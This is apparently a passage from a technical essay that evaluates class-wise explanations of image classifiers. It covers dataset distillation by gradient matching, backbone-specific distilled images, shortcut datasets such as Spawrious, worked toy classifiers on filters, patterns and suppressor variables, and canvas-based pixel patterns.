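The comparison covers all classes at once, so the target includes the contrast between them. The cosine depends on the directions of the two gradients but not their lengths, so a synthetic image can exaggerate what sets its class apart, provided the other images do so to a similar degree.

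This may explain what Cazenavette and colleagues found when they plotted the DINO-v2 features of training photographs and distilled images for ten classes of fruit. The distilled images tended to lie at the edge of their class's cluster or outside it. They suspect that distillation packs especially discriminative features into each image, which would make it closer to a caricature of the class than to a typical member.

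Matching alone gave poor pictures that worked mainly for the backbone that produced them, so Cazenavette and colleagues added three remedies. The optimiser adjusts a pyramid of nine images, from a single pixel up to 256 by 256, which the method enlarges and adds together. It starts with the coarsest level and adds a finer one every 200 steps. Random flips, crops and noise change the synthetic images at every step, and each batch includes up to ten altered copies of each image. A colour transformation from *Feature Visualization* discourages oversaturated colours. These remedies closely resemble those used in activation maximisation, so a distilled image may look realistic partly because of the same kind of image prior.

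The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of probes trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with different training sets.

| Training set | CLIP | DINO-v2 | EVA-02 | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distilled image per class | 63.0 | 75.0 | 70.3 | 63.2 |
| The photograph nearest to each distilled image | 38.8 | 67.7 | 49.9 | 56.4 |
| The photograph nearest to each class average | 53.9 | 69.5 | 58.1 | 57.4 |
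| One random photograph per class | 31.7 | 50.3 | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| All 1.3 million photographs | 78.7 | 83.0 | 81.7 | 76.5 |

With DINO-v2, a probe trained on a thousand synthetic images comes within 8 percentage points of the accuracy of one trained on 1.3 million photographs. The probe sees only one labelled image per class, but the optimiser used the labels of the whole dataset to compute those images. Averaged over the four backbones, probes trained on the synthetic images beat those trained on the best real photographs by 8 points.

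The second row is more interesting for explanation. "Nearest" means closest in features, so these photographs are the closest real equivalents of the distilled images. With every backbone, they train worse probes than the photographs nearest to the class averages. A distilled image is evidently useful because of content that its nearest real equivalent lacks, so a person who looks at it and thinks of a similar photograph may be missing what makes it useful.

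The advantage over photographs grows when the classes are hard to tell apart. The distilled images lead the best real photographs by an average of 12 points on Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds, and by about 10 on a set of 200 bird species. Cazenavette and colleagues suggest that a single photograph is unlikely to show everything that separates one breed from the other 119.

High accuracy alone is still weak evidence that an image explains its class, because a good backbone accounts for most of that accuracy. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, DINO-v2 reaches 99.6% with distilled images and 98.8% with one random photograph per kind, which nobody would treat as an explanation of the class.

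### What random weights leave out

Linear Gradient Matching computes its images without training any probes. It draws each probe at random, uses it for a single comparison and discards it. The images therefore show how the labelled photographs, after the backbone has turned them into features, would change an untrained probe. They cannot show what a particular trained classifier learned, because the method doesn't use one.

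Replacing the random probe with a finished one wouldn't solve this. In the gradient formula, each photograph of class $k$ contributes to that class's weights in proportion to $1 - P_k$. A finished classifier gives most of its training photographs a $P_k$ close to 1, so they contribute almost nothing, and the photographs it misclassifies or classifies with low confidence dominate the gradient. An image matched at the finished classifier's weights would summarise the hard cases, which could be useful, but it would be a poor guide to what the classifier learned from typical bees.

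A linear probe's final weights depend little on the random weights it starts from, because fitting one layer to the features of a fixed backbone is a simple problem. The features and the labelled photographs largely determine the result. An image that captures how the two interact at the start of training can therefore still reveal something about the finished probe, though it may miss whatever the later steps correct.

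A network that learns all its layers from the data can change more during training, and Yang and colleagues examined how much of this change a distilled set captures. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small colour pictures in ten classes, and a three-layer convolutional network. They compared four distillation methods: gradient matching, the direct two-level method, trajectory matching (which matches a stretch of the training run) and distribution matching (which matches features).

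In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues compare predictions. A network trained on distilled images is less accurate than one trained on all the data. A network could be less accurate in at least two ways, by training on only part of the data or by training on all of it but stopping early. Yang and colleagues trained 520 networks on random subsets of between 0.5% and 5% of the photographs, and kept those whose accuracy was within one percentage point of that of the network trained on distilled images. They also trained a network on the full data and stopped when its accuracy was closest to that of the distilled-image network. This was after 35 steps of a 300-step run for gradient matching, and after 130 steps for the two-level method.

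With all four methods, the network trained on distilled images agreed more often with networks whose training was stopped early than with those trained on subsets. Because the networks had similar accuracy, the agreement doesn't simply reflect how many images each classified correctly. This is good evidence that the distilled images teach roughly what a network learns early in training.

Two further experiments support this, with varying strength. In one, Yang and colleagues trained a network on real photographs and tested it on the distilled images during training. Its accuracy on the distilled images stopped rising after about 150 steps, while its accuracy on real test pictures continued to improve. This is weak evidence for trajectory matching and the two-level method, because accuracy on their images had reached 100% and couldn't rise further. It is more informative for gradient matching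 and distribution matching, where accuracy levelled off at 70% to 80%. In the other experiment, they measured how sharply the loss on the distilled images curves as the weights change. For trajectory matching and the two-level method, the curvature became nearly flat within one or two passes through the training data, so later training had little further effect on the loss for these images.

The early lessons are meaningful. Yang and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a given prediction, to link one distilled car image to the recognition of yellow cars and another to cars in car parks. A class-wise explanation should reveal this sort of content. The finding also supports Mann's point that a class may need several pictures.

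But some of the images' pixel values lie outside the range that a screen can display. When Yang and colleagues clipped the values from the two-level method to the normal range, the accuracy of the network trained on them fell from 58% to 44%. A person looking at the displayed images therefore doesn't see everything the network learned from. Linear Gradient Matching avoids this problem by keeping every pixel within the range. Distilled images also combine badly with photographs. Adding between 2 and 50 photographs per class to ten distilled images per class sometimes lowered accuracy, whereas adding photographs to other photographs reliably helped. The drop in accuracy would be surprising if distilled images were simply very informative examples of their class.

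For networks trained from scratch, the sceptic has a strong case. A distilled set mostly reflects the early part of training, and the finished classifier may no longer rely on the same features. Using the set to explain the finished classifier therefore requires separate evidence that the classifier still relies on what the images show.

### The same data with different backbones

The stronger claim, that distilled images are only summaries of the data, has much less support. Cazenavette and colleagues gave all four backbones the same photographs and labels, so differences between the resulting images must come from the backbones or from chance in the search. The images differ visibly in structure, texture and colour, and each backbone has something like its own style. The contrast between CLIP and MoCo-v3 is especially clear.

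The transfer experiments quantify style, which is hard to judge by eye. Each row gives the backbone that produced the images, and each column gives the backbone used with a probe trained on those images. The figures are again accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Images computed with | CLIP | DINO-v2 | EVA-02 | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.0 | 56.4 | 59.7 | 39.5 |
| DINO-v2 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
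| EVA-02 | 55.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 51.8 |
| MoCo-v3 | 41.4 | 66.9 | 57.2 | 63.2 |

In every column, the backbone's own images give the highest accuracy, 3 to 8 percentage points above the best images from another backbone. This suggests that the images reflect the backbone as well as the data. But much of their content is also useful to other backbones. A MoCo-v3 probe trained on DINO-v2's images is only 3 points less accurate than one trained on MoCo-v3's own images, and it is more accurate than one trained on the photographs nearest to MoCo-v3's class averages.

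Distilled images also transfer better between more similar backbones. Cazenavette and colleagues measured similarity by listing each picture's nearest neighbours under two backbones and counting how many the lists share. DINO-v2 and EVA-02 are the most similar pair (0.39), and CLIP and MoCo-v3 the least (0.18). To test transfer, they assigned each picture the class of the nearest distilled image. For each backbone's images, ranking the other three backbones by similarity gives the same order as ranking them by how well the images worked in this test.

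The pattern is less consistent across backbones. In this test, DINO-v2's images work better for CLIP than EVA-02's do, even though EVA-02 is more similar to CLIP. Similarity is clearly not the only influence, and four backbones give only six pairs to compare. Still, these results would be hard to explain if the images contained nothing specific to the backbone.

Good transfer has an awkward side for anyone who wants an explanation. Distillation researchers generally want images that work for many networks, and the failure of distilled images to transfer between network designs is a well-known complaint. An explanation of one network should include its quirks, which are exactly what other networks don't share. Removing the remedies one at a time, on a 100-class version of ImageNet, shows how the two aims pull apart:

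| Version of the method | Accuracy with the same backbone | Accuracy with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| All remedies | 87.2 | 77.8 |
| Without the colour transformation | 86.5 | 76.4 |
| Without the pyramid | 85.7 | 67.1 |
| Without random changes | 68.6 | 33.3 |

Without the pyramid, the images fill with fine, incoherent patterns. These images train a probe on the same backbone almost as well as the realistic ones, but they are much less useful for training probes on the other three backbones. The fine patterns therefore carry information that is more specific to the backbone. The pyramid makes the images readable to people and useful to other networks, but it probably also hides some of what is peculiar to the model.

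Accuracy therefore cannot determine which picture of the class is right. A pineapple made of high-frequency patterns and a recognisable pineapple can both be good training images for the same backbone. Choosing the recognisable one means favouring plausibility.

In another experiment, Cazenavette and colleagues varied the data instead. They distilled ArtBench, a collection of paintings in ten styles. Their backbone was an earlier model in the DINO series, trained only on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs of the real world. The distilled images were still recognisable as the styles. They were not copies of real pictures, since for Realism, Renaissance and Romanticism they were colourful, while the nearest real pictures in the backbone's features were black and white.

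They take this as a sign of how well the backbone generalises. It also shows how much the labelled data contribute, because the backbone had no class called "Romanticism" and the definition of the class must have come from the paintings. A distilled image is best understood as a product of both the labelled images, which define the class, and the backbone's features, which limit which aspects of it can appear. Distilled images are therefore well suited to comparing backbones on the same data, but less useful for explaining one classifier in isolation, because a single image does not show which parts come from the data and which from the backbone.

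### Dogs and their backgrounds

The most useful comparison of this kind uses Spawrious, a dataset of four dog breeds with a planted shortcut. In the training pictures, each breed has its own background: bulldogs are in forest, corgis in desert, dachshunds on mountains and labradors in snow. The test pictures have different pairings, with corgis in forest and bulldogs on mountains. After training on all the training pictures, a DINO-v2 probe labels 78.1% of the test pictures correctly, and a MoCo-v3 probe only 35.8%.

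The distilled images offer a possible reason. Those from DINO-v2 show abstract but mostly recognisable dogs of the right breeds, while in those from MoCo-v3 a person can make out little besides the background. Cazenavette and colleagues conclude that MoCo-v3 relies on the backgrounds. The comparison is well designed because both backbones had the same photographs, with the same perfect match between breed and background. If the distilled images summarised only the data, they would have shown the forest equally clearly for both backbones.

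The conclusion is probably broadly right, but judging by the accuracies, the synthetic images seem to exaggerate it. Each test image shows a dog against a background that was paired with a different breed in training. A probe that used only the background would get every test image wrong, and one that guessed at random would get about 25% right. The MoCo-v3 probe does better than both, so it must use some information from the dogs.

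The distilled images seem to contain some of this information too, even though people can't see it. A probe trained only on the four MoCo-v3 images reaches 32.7%. The margin over guessing is small, and the figure may be slightly too high because Cazenavette and colleagues used accuracy on the test pictures to decide when to stop training. If the margin is real, anyone who looks at these images and concludes that they contain only scenery is mistaken.

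With DINO-v2, the distilled images train a probe to 80.8% accuracy, but the single photograph nearest to each class average does about as well, at 80.2%, even though it includes the misleading background. The probe's robustness therefore doesn't come from the clear dogs in the distilled images. The backbone's features apparently separate the breeds well enough that one ordinary photograph of each is sufficient. Averaged over the four backbones, distilled images do no better on Spawrious than the photographs nearest the class averages (48.3% against 48.4%).

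Results on Waterbirds, a second dataset with misleading backgrounds, are weak evidence that the distilled images represent the difference between its two classes, land birds and water birds. The distilled images average 79.0%, against 65.5% for the photographs nearest to the class averages. But three of the four backbones score almost exactly 78%, and a probe that labelled every picture "land bird" would do the same, because land birds make up about 78% of the standard test set. Only DINO-v2, at 82.1%, is clearly above that level.

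Cazenavette and colleagues compare the accuracies of their probes but not their individual predictions. If the synthetic MoCo-v3 images faithfully represent what a probe learns from the full Spawrious data, then a probe trained on them and one trained on the photographs should make the same mistakes, such as calling a corgi in the forest a bulldog. The two probes have similar accuracies, 32.7% and 35.8%, but could still make quite different mistakes. The most direct check would be to compare their predictions picture by picture, as Yang and colleagues did on CIFAR-10.

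## Two small classifiers worked by hand

A classifier with only two inputs shows how the objective alone affects a class picture, because it needs no image prior and every answer takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Both classifiers below are invented, although the first adds numbers to an example from research on brain recordings.

### A classifier that subtracts noise

An "image" in this example has two pixels, or features. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the noise $n$ is $+2$ or $-2$. All four combinations are equally likely. Feature 1 contains the label plus the noise, and feature 2 contains only the noise, so the input is $x = (y+n,\; n)$. The classifier has the weights $w = (a, -a)$, with $a$ above 0, and its score is

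$$S = a(y+n) - an = ay.$$

The noise cancels. The classifier predicts $+1$ when the score is positive, so it is always right.

| Label | Noise | Input | Score | Score with feature 2 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | (3, 2) | $a$ | $3a$ |
| +1 | −2 | (−1, −2) | $a$ | $-a$ |
| −1 | +2 | (1, 2) | $-a$ | $a$ |
| −1 | −2 | (−3, −2) | $-a$ | $-3a$ |

The score for the class $+1$, $a(x_1 - x_2)$, has no maximum unless the size of the input is limited, so here activation maximisation uses inputs of length $\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2} = 1$. The score rises fastest in the direction $(1, -1)$, so its maximum is at $(0.71, -0.71)$, where it equals $1.41a$.

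Gradient matching uses the training loss, here $L = \log(1 + e^{-yS})$. Its gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -q\,y\,x, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{yS}},$$

where $q$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. Both inputs with the label $+1$ have the score $a$, so they share the same $q$. Their average gradient is

$$-q \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(3, 2) + (-1, -2)\big] = -q\,(1, 0).$$

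A single synthetic image at the class mean, $(1, 0)$, also has the score $a$, so it gives the same $q$ and the same gradient for every value of $a$.

Both images have a positive value for feature 1, but they differ on feature 2. The last column of the table shows that the classifier depends on feature 2. Without it, accuracy on the four inputs falls from 100% to 50%. The activation-maximisation image shows this dependence and its direction. The gradient-matched image has a zero for feature 2, but this does not mean that the feature has no influence.

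The first image is misleading as a description of the class, however. It suggests that members of the class have a low value in feature 2, when half have $+2$ and half have $-2$, exactly as in the other class. The mean correctly reflects this even split with a zero in feature 2, but it isn't a typical member either, since no real input has a zero there.

The match is not quite unique, because when $a = 1$ an image at about $(1.6, 0)$ produces the same gradient as $(1, 0)$. The image's larger size would increase the gradient, but the classifier is also more confident about it, which makes $q$ smaller, and the two effects cancel. Matching the gradient at a second value of $a$ rules this image out, and so does adding a constant to the score and also matching the gradient with respect to that constant. A comparison that ignores the length of the gradient, like the cosine in Linear Gradient Matching,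 would accept any positive multiple of $(1, 0)$ if it used only this class.

### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used this set-up, without the specific numbers, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to warn brain researchers against reading a classifier's weights as a map of brain activity. One sensor picks up a signal together with a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the disturbance. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so it gives both sensors equally strong weights even though the second doesn't pick up the signal.

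They call the weights a filter and distinguish it from the pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each input. A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else, and the second task can pull it a long way from the pattern. For a single score, they show that the pattern is the covariance matrix of the inputs times the weights, divided by the variance of the score. (A covariance measures how two quantities vary together.) For the classifier above, this gives

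$$\frac{1}{a^2}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a \\ -a \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/a \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 5 is the variance of feature 1, of which 1 comes from the label and 4 from the noise. Feature 2 has a variance of 4, and its covariance with feature 1 is also 4. Multiplying the pattern by $a$, the score of the class $+1$, gives $(1, 0)$, which is the gradient-matched image. So in this example, activation maximisation recovers the filter, and gradient matching at the trained weights recovers the pattern.

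The filter can depend more on the noise than on the class. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) made this point in *Learning how to explain neural networks* with almost the same toy model. Suppose feature 2 picks up only half of the noise, so that $x = (y+n,\; n/2)$. The classifier must double the weight on feature 2 to cancel the noise. This moves the activation-maximisation image to $(0.45, -0.89)$, even though the label appears in the data exactly as before and the class mean is still $(1, 0)$.

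Haufe and colleagues also give an example with weights of 1 and 2 in which the larger weight belongs to the input without any class information, so looking only at the largest weights doesn't solve the problem. In a simulation, they mixed a signal, a distractor and noise into 64 channels and repeated this 100 times. The weights of three versions of a linear classifier had correlations of only 0.44 to 0.76 with the signal's true pattern, while the patterns they calculated from those weights reached at least 0.96. These are linear classifiers on data built to have a strong distractor, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about photographs.

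The pattern and the class mean agree in the first example only because the score follows the label perfectly. In general, the pattern depends on the classifier's score, while the class mean depends only on the labelled data. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) argue in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* that their own method, which estimates patterns from a model's output near one input, would explain the task and not the model if it used the true labels instead of that output. The same objection applies to $(1, 0)$ as an explanation of this classifier.

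### Suppressor variables

Feature 2 is a suppressor variable, an input that has no statistical relation to the label but still improves the prediction. On its own it gives 50% accuracy. A rule with a single threshold on feature 1 gets at most 75%, and the weighted sum of both gets 100%. (A rule with several thresholds could read the label from feature 1 alone, because the invented noise takes only two values. Noise spread over a continuous range would prevent this.)

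In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. They suggest that lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the class object could play this role in pictures. They also question what it means for a model to "use" a suppressor. In the example above, reversing the noise at its source changes both features together, and the score remains $ay$. The score changes only if someone alters feature 2 separately, which creates inputs that never occur in the data.

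Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how common explanation methods behave on a two-feature classifier of this kind under continuous noise. The gradient gives the suppressor some importance, as do tests that remove a feature or shuffle its values between inputs, but the pattern gives it none. In the example above, shuffling feature 2 lowers accuracy to 75%, and shuffling feature 1 lowers it to 50%.

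Wilming and colleagues count it as a failure when an explanation gives importance to the suppressor, because they require an important feature to be statistically related to the label. That requirement seems too strict when the question is about the classifier itself. Feature 2 affects the score, and an explanation that left it out would lead to wrong predictions about altered inputs. Their warning is sound for anyone who concludes from the explanation that the feature belongs to the class.

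This matters when someone uses an activation-maximisation image to look for shortcuts. A patch of sky in the image could mean the class usually appears outdoors and the network has learned to count sky as evidence. It could also mean the network uses the sky's brightness to correct for the lighting. The image alone isn't enough to tell whether the sky is a shortcut or a suppressor. Checking how often sky appears in each class would help, since a shortcut must be related to the label in the training data. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) calls the effect hard to estimate and suggests it may vary considerably between fields.

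### Training on the matched image

A representation set should be able to train a new classifier, but the image $(1, 0)$ fails at this. Suppose a new classifier starts with zero weights and trains only on $(1, 0)$ for the class $+1$ and its mirror image $(-1, 0)$ for the class $-1$. Every training step changes the weight of feature 1 and leaves the weight of feature 2 at zero. The trained classifier gets 50% of the real inputs right, no better than guessing.

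This is because the gradients match at the start and at the trained weights but not in between. With a step size of 1, training on the four real inputs goes as follows.

1. At the weights $(0, 0)$, every $q$ is 0.5. The average step is $0.5 \times (1, 0)$, so the weights become $(0.5, 0)$. The synthetic images would have produced the same step.
2. The classifier now gives the wrong label a probability of 0.18 for the input $(3, 2)$ and 0.62 for $(-1, -2)$. The average step is $\tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.18\,(3, 2) + 0.62\,(-1, -2)\big] = (-0.04, -0.44)$. The class $-1$ contributes the same amount, because its inputs are mirror images.
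3. The weights become $(0.46, -0.44)$, and the classifier gets all four inputs right.

In the second step, the classifier learns to subtract the noise because the input it gets wrong now counts more than the one it gets right. A single image matched at the weights $(0.5, 0)$ would be about $(-0.07, -0.86)$, which shows feature 2's role clearly but feature 1's hardly at all.

*Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2022) states the aim of making training on synthetic data follow the real training path. Whether it does therefore depends on where the gradients match. No single image can match both steps, since the first requires $(1, 0)$ and the second something close to $(0, -0.9)$.

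The direct two-level objective, which evaluates synthetic images by the classifier they produce, avoids the problem. If the two synthetic images are again mirror images of each other, training from zero can only move the weights along the line through them. The score is free of noise only when that line runs in the direction $(1, -1)$. The best synthetic image for the class $+1$ therefore points in the same direction as the activation-maximisation image. So the omission comes from matching gradients at weights where the real inputs happen to average out the omitted dependence. This example doesn't show that representation sets as such hide what a classifier depends on.

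### A class with two kinds of member

The second classifier has no noise, but its class contains two different things, as a grocery-store class contains both produce and storefronts. Half of the members are $(1, 0)$ and the other half are $(0, 1)$. The network first applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and then adds the results with the output weights $v = (1, 1)$:

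$$S = v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

It assigns an input to the class when the score is above 0.5. Every real member scores 1.

Among inputs of length 1, $(0.71, 0.71)$ has the highest score, 1.41, but no member of the class combines the two features. The image correctly shows that both features raise the score and that their effects add up. It doesn't show that either feature alone would be enough, so a viewer might conclude that the network requires both produce and a storefront.

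As in the earlier grocery-store example, the result depends on where the search starts. If both features start positive, the search ends at the mixture. If only one does, the ReLU blocks any gradient for the other, and the search ends at $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$. If both start negative, the image never changes. Each combination of signs occurs in about a quarter of random starts, so a dozen runs would probably produce both kinds of member and the mixture.

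For gradient matching, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-S})$, leaving out the threshold of 0.5 to keep the sums short. Including it would change the sizes below but not the comparison. The gradient with respect to the output weights is $-q$ times the outputs of the two ReLUs. At a score of 1, $q$ is 0.269, so the gradient averaged over the two kinds of member has sizes $0.269 \times (0.5, 0.5) = (0.134, 0.134)$. One synthetic image at $(0.5, 0.5)$ also has a score of 1 and produces the same gradient. It is a blend of the two kinds, like two photographs overlaid at half strength. *Dataset Condensation via Efficient Synthetic-Data Parameterization* (2022) interprets gradient matching as matching weighted averages of features, which explains why it readily produces blends.

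Allowing two images doesn't necessarily separate the kinds. Every pair of the form $(p, 1-p)$ and $(1-p, p)$, with $p$ between 0 and 1, matches the gradient exactly, because each image scores 1 and the average is always $(0.5, 0.5)$. These pairs include the real members, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, as well as two copies of the blend. Since they all match equally well, the pair the optimiser finds depends on where it starts.

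The pairs come apart at other output weights, such as $v = (2, 0)$:

| Two images | Scores | Values of $q$ | Gradient sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ | 2 and 0 | 0.119 and 0.5 | (0.060, 0.250) |
| Two copies of $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 1 and 1 | 0.269 and 0.269 | (0.134, 0.134) |

At these weights the network recognises one kind of member and misses the other, so the missed kind dominates the gradient. The blend contains some of each kind, so it can't reproduce this imbalance. Of all the pairs that match at $(1, 1)$, only the real pair also matches at $(2, 0)$. Matching along the training path can therefore recover a distinction that matching at a single point misses.

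Whether it does depends on the path training takes. If the output weights start equal, the two kinds of member affect them equally, so the weights stay equal and the blends match at every step. Unequal random starting weights break this symmetry. The random probes in Linear Gradient Matching therefore have a further use, since each new probe is another chance to tell a blend from a real mixture of members.

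If the first layer is also trained, its gradients can help separate the real pair from the blend. In the real pair, feature 2 is zero whenever the first ReLU is active, so the weight from feature 2 to that ReLU gets no gradient. In the blend, both features are present, and the same weight gets a gradient of size 0.134. Matching the gradients of both layers therefore rules out the copies even at $v = (1, 1)$. The ambiguity is worst for methods that match only the final layer's gradients.

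### What changes in a deep network

Some evidence indicates that noise shapes the weights of deep networks as it does in the first example. Kindermans and colleagues tested this on individual neurons in the ImageNet classifier VGG-16. For each neuron, they estimated the part of its input that carried the signal, subtracted it and checked how well the remainder predicted the neuron's output. After a good estimate is subtracted, the remainder should predict the output poorly. In the first layer, estimates based on the weight direction removed some of the information. In higher layers, they did little better than random directions, while patterns learned from the data did much better. This suggests that many of the weights serve to cancel distractors, although the test concerned single neurons, not pictures of a class.

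A single pattern may also no longer be enough, because a neuron with a ReLU only has to cancel the distractors in inputs that activate it, so the relevant noise can differ from one group of inputs to another. Kindermans and colleagues found that one linear pattern per neuron missed a good deal of the information in the network's last layers, and used two patterns, one for active and one for inactive neurons. According to Gjølbye and colleagues, even this extension has shown weaknesses on synthetic test images with suppressors and nonlinear classes.

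Gjølbye and colleagues also give a small nonlinear example that combines a suppressor with two kinds of member. Two independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ are positive or negative, and the label is $+1$ when their signs agree. The input is $(s_1 + d,\; s_2 - d,\; d)$, where $d$ is noise, and the best classifier uses the score

$$S = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2.$$

They show that the gradient at an individual input usually gives the suppressor, feature 3, some importance, which for this score equals $s_1 - s_2$.

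Class-wise images of the same classifier behave differently. The average member of the class $+1$ is $(0, 0, 0)$, a blank image that explains nothing, because members with two positive signals cancel those with two negative ones. Activation maximisation at length 1 ends at $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$ or at its mirror image, depending on the start. The gradient at that point is also $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$, so it points straight outward and no sideways step improves the score. The image therefore has a zero in feature 3, just like the gradient-matched image in the first example. The classifier still needs feature 3, however. If the noise is large and someone sets this feature to zero, the score is close to $-d^2$ for most inputs, and the classifier labels nearly everything $-1$. A nonlinear network may therefore rely on a feature for ordinary inputs even when that feature is missing from an activation-maximisation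 image.

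## Pixel patterns that turn other images into the class

Zhao and colleagues search an existing image, which they call the canvas, for a few pixels that make the network predict a chosen target class when copied onto pictures of other classes. As in activation maximisation, the trained weights stay fixed and the search raises the network's output for one class. But the optimiser can only choose pixels from the canvas, whereas in activation maximisation it sets every pixel. The canvas pixels usually come from photographs, so the method also depends on real data, as a representation set does.

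### The mask and the canvas

A mask $m$ has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. It controls how the canvas $x_c$ mixes with a picture $x_n$ from another class:

$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x_c + (1-m) \odot x_n.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mixture shows the canvas where the mask is 1 and the other picture where it is 0. The loss for the target class $y$ has two terms,

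$$L = -\log P_y(\tilde{x}) + \frac{\alpha}{n}\,\|m\|_1,$$

where $P_y$ is the probability the network gives to the target class, $n$ is the number of pixels and $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask values. The first term falls as the network becomes more confident in the target class. The second grows with the amount of canvas in the mixture, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. One mask has to work for many different pictures $x_n$, so the search can't adapt the pattern to any single picture.

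The gradient shows which pixels end up in the pattern. A small increase in the mask value of pixel $i$ lowers the loss at the rate

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i} = \frac{\partial \log P_y}{\partial \tilde{x}_i}\,(x_{c,i} - x_{n,i}) - \frac{\alpha}{n}.$$

Suppose the log probability rises by 0.5 per unit of brightness at this pixel. If the canvas has brightness 0.9 there, the log probability is 0.35 higher than with a picture's brightness of 0.2, and no higher than with a picture's brightness of 0.9. The mask therefore marks places where the canvas differs from the other pictures in a way that raises the log probability. Blue sky could matter a lot to a network's "aeroplane" score and still be missing from the aeroplane pattern if many of the other pictures have the same sky in the same place.

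After the search, a clipping step sets every mask value above a threshold $\gamma$ to 1 and the rest to 0. The threshold determines the size of the pattern, for example 5% of the image. Clipping changes the pattern somewhat, because pixels used at half strength in the search now appear at full strength and the faintest pixels disappear.

Zhao and colleagues use four kinds of canvas:

- a positive canvas is a picture of the target class that the network classifies very confidently;
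- a negative canvas is a picture of another class that the network confidently mistakes for the target class;
- a random canvas is any picture of the target class;
- a white canvas has only white pixels.

For the photographic canvases, they run the search on several candidates and keep the pattern with the lowest loss.

They measure the pattern's predictive power, which is the share of test pictures from other classes that the network assigns to the target class once the clipped pattern is applied. A pattern with no effect would have a predictive power close to zero, since a good network rarely mistakes other classes for the target.

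For the same toy bee classifier, this number can be 50% or zero depending on the canvas. Suppose a car covers 10%, 15%, 30% and 50% of the frame in four pictures, with car scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. If the canvas contains a bee, the search can fill 5% of the frame with stripes. As long as the stripes don't cover the car, they give a bee score of 0.4, which is higher than the car score in the first two pictures, so the predictive power is 50%. If the canvas contains only flowers, the same area of petals gives a bee score of 0.15, which is lower than all four car scores, so the predictive power is zero.

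The size limit also favours stripes over petals for the bee canvas. In this respect, the pattern resembles an activation-maximisation image more than a summary of the training data.

### Patterns from photographs

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Patterns covering 5% of the image, which is about 51 pixels on CIFAR-10 and about 2,500 on a standard ImageNet picture, reached a mean predictive power of roughly 60%. This figure is approximate because Zhao and colleagues report the ImageNet mean as 70.1% in one comparison and 62.3% in another.

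This is strong evidence of what suffices to change a prediction. The pattern has to outweigh the evidence for the original class, most of which is still visible, in pictures that may have little in common. But this doesn't show that the pixels are necessary for recognising an ordinary member of the class.

On ImageNet, the patterns differ from one canvas to another. A single pattern therefore gives limited information about a class, because a second canvas may produce a different pattern that is just as true of the network. The toy example suggests one reason, which is that each canvas offers only some of the features that could raise the score. Another reason is variety within the class. Multifaceted feature visualisation found several quite different images for "grocery store", and photographs of produce and of a storefront would likewise give the mask different features to draw on.

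The patterns also change over the training epochs (passes through the training data). Each class-wise pattern is specific to one set of weights, so a researcher can compare the finished network's pattern with an earlier one. This is useful because distilled images tend to reflect what a network learns early in training. The comparison is clearest when the canvas is fixed. Otherwise, the pattern might change only because the network is now most confident about a different photograph.

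Zhao and colleagues conclude that networks trained on clean data learn abstract shapes together with some texture. However, the shapes may come from the canvas. If a mask keeps 5% of a photograph of a ship, and those pixels lie close together, the result will often look like part of a ship even if the network responds to another property of those pixels, such as their colour.

The white canvas addresses this objection. All its pixels are the same, so any recognisable outline in the pattern must come from the choice of pixels. That choice depends on the network and on the pictures of other classes, neither of which contains an outline copied from a photograph of the target class.

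This is a good answer for outlines, but it can't support the claim about texture, because a white canvas has none. The choice of white also affects the pattern. In the gradient above, the factor $x_{c,i} - x_{n,i}$ is large over dark pixels and close to zero over bright ones, so the pattern partly reflects where the other pictures tend to be dark. People also readily see objects in white blobs when they already know the class name. A fairer test would show people the white patterns without labels and ask them to match each one to a class.

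### Letting the optimiser paint the canvas

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues let the optimiser learn the canvas as well as the mask. This version is the closest to activation maximisation, because the pixel values no longer have to come from a photograph. On ImageNet, the learned patterns have no meaningful shapes, and their pixels gather in the corners of the image. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that free optimisation finds regions the network has learned poorly, whereas a photographic canvas keeps the search in regions it has learned well.

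These pixels are still faithful to the model if they make it predict "bee" on pictures of cars and dogs, even though photographs of bees will rarely contain anything similar. A pattern taken from a photograph with the same predictive power equally supports the claim that the pixels are sufficient for the prediction, and it is more relevant to ordinary pictures because its pixels appear in at least one photograph.

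Whether the regions are "poorly learned" depends partly on what "region" means. If a region is a part of the frame, the claim is that the network learned little about corners. But every training picture has corners, and they often show the sky, grass or water around an object.

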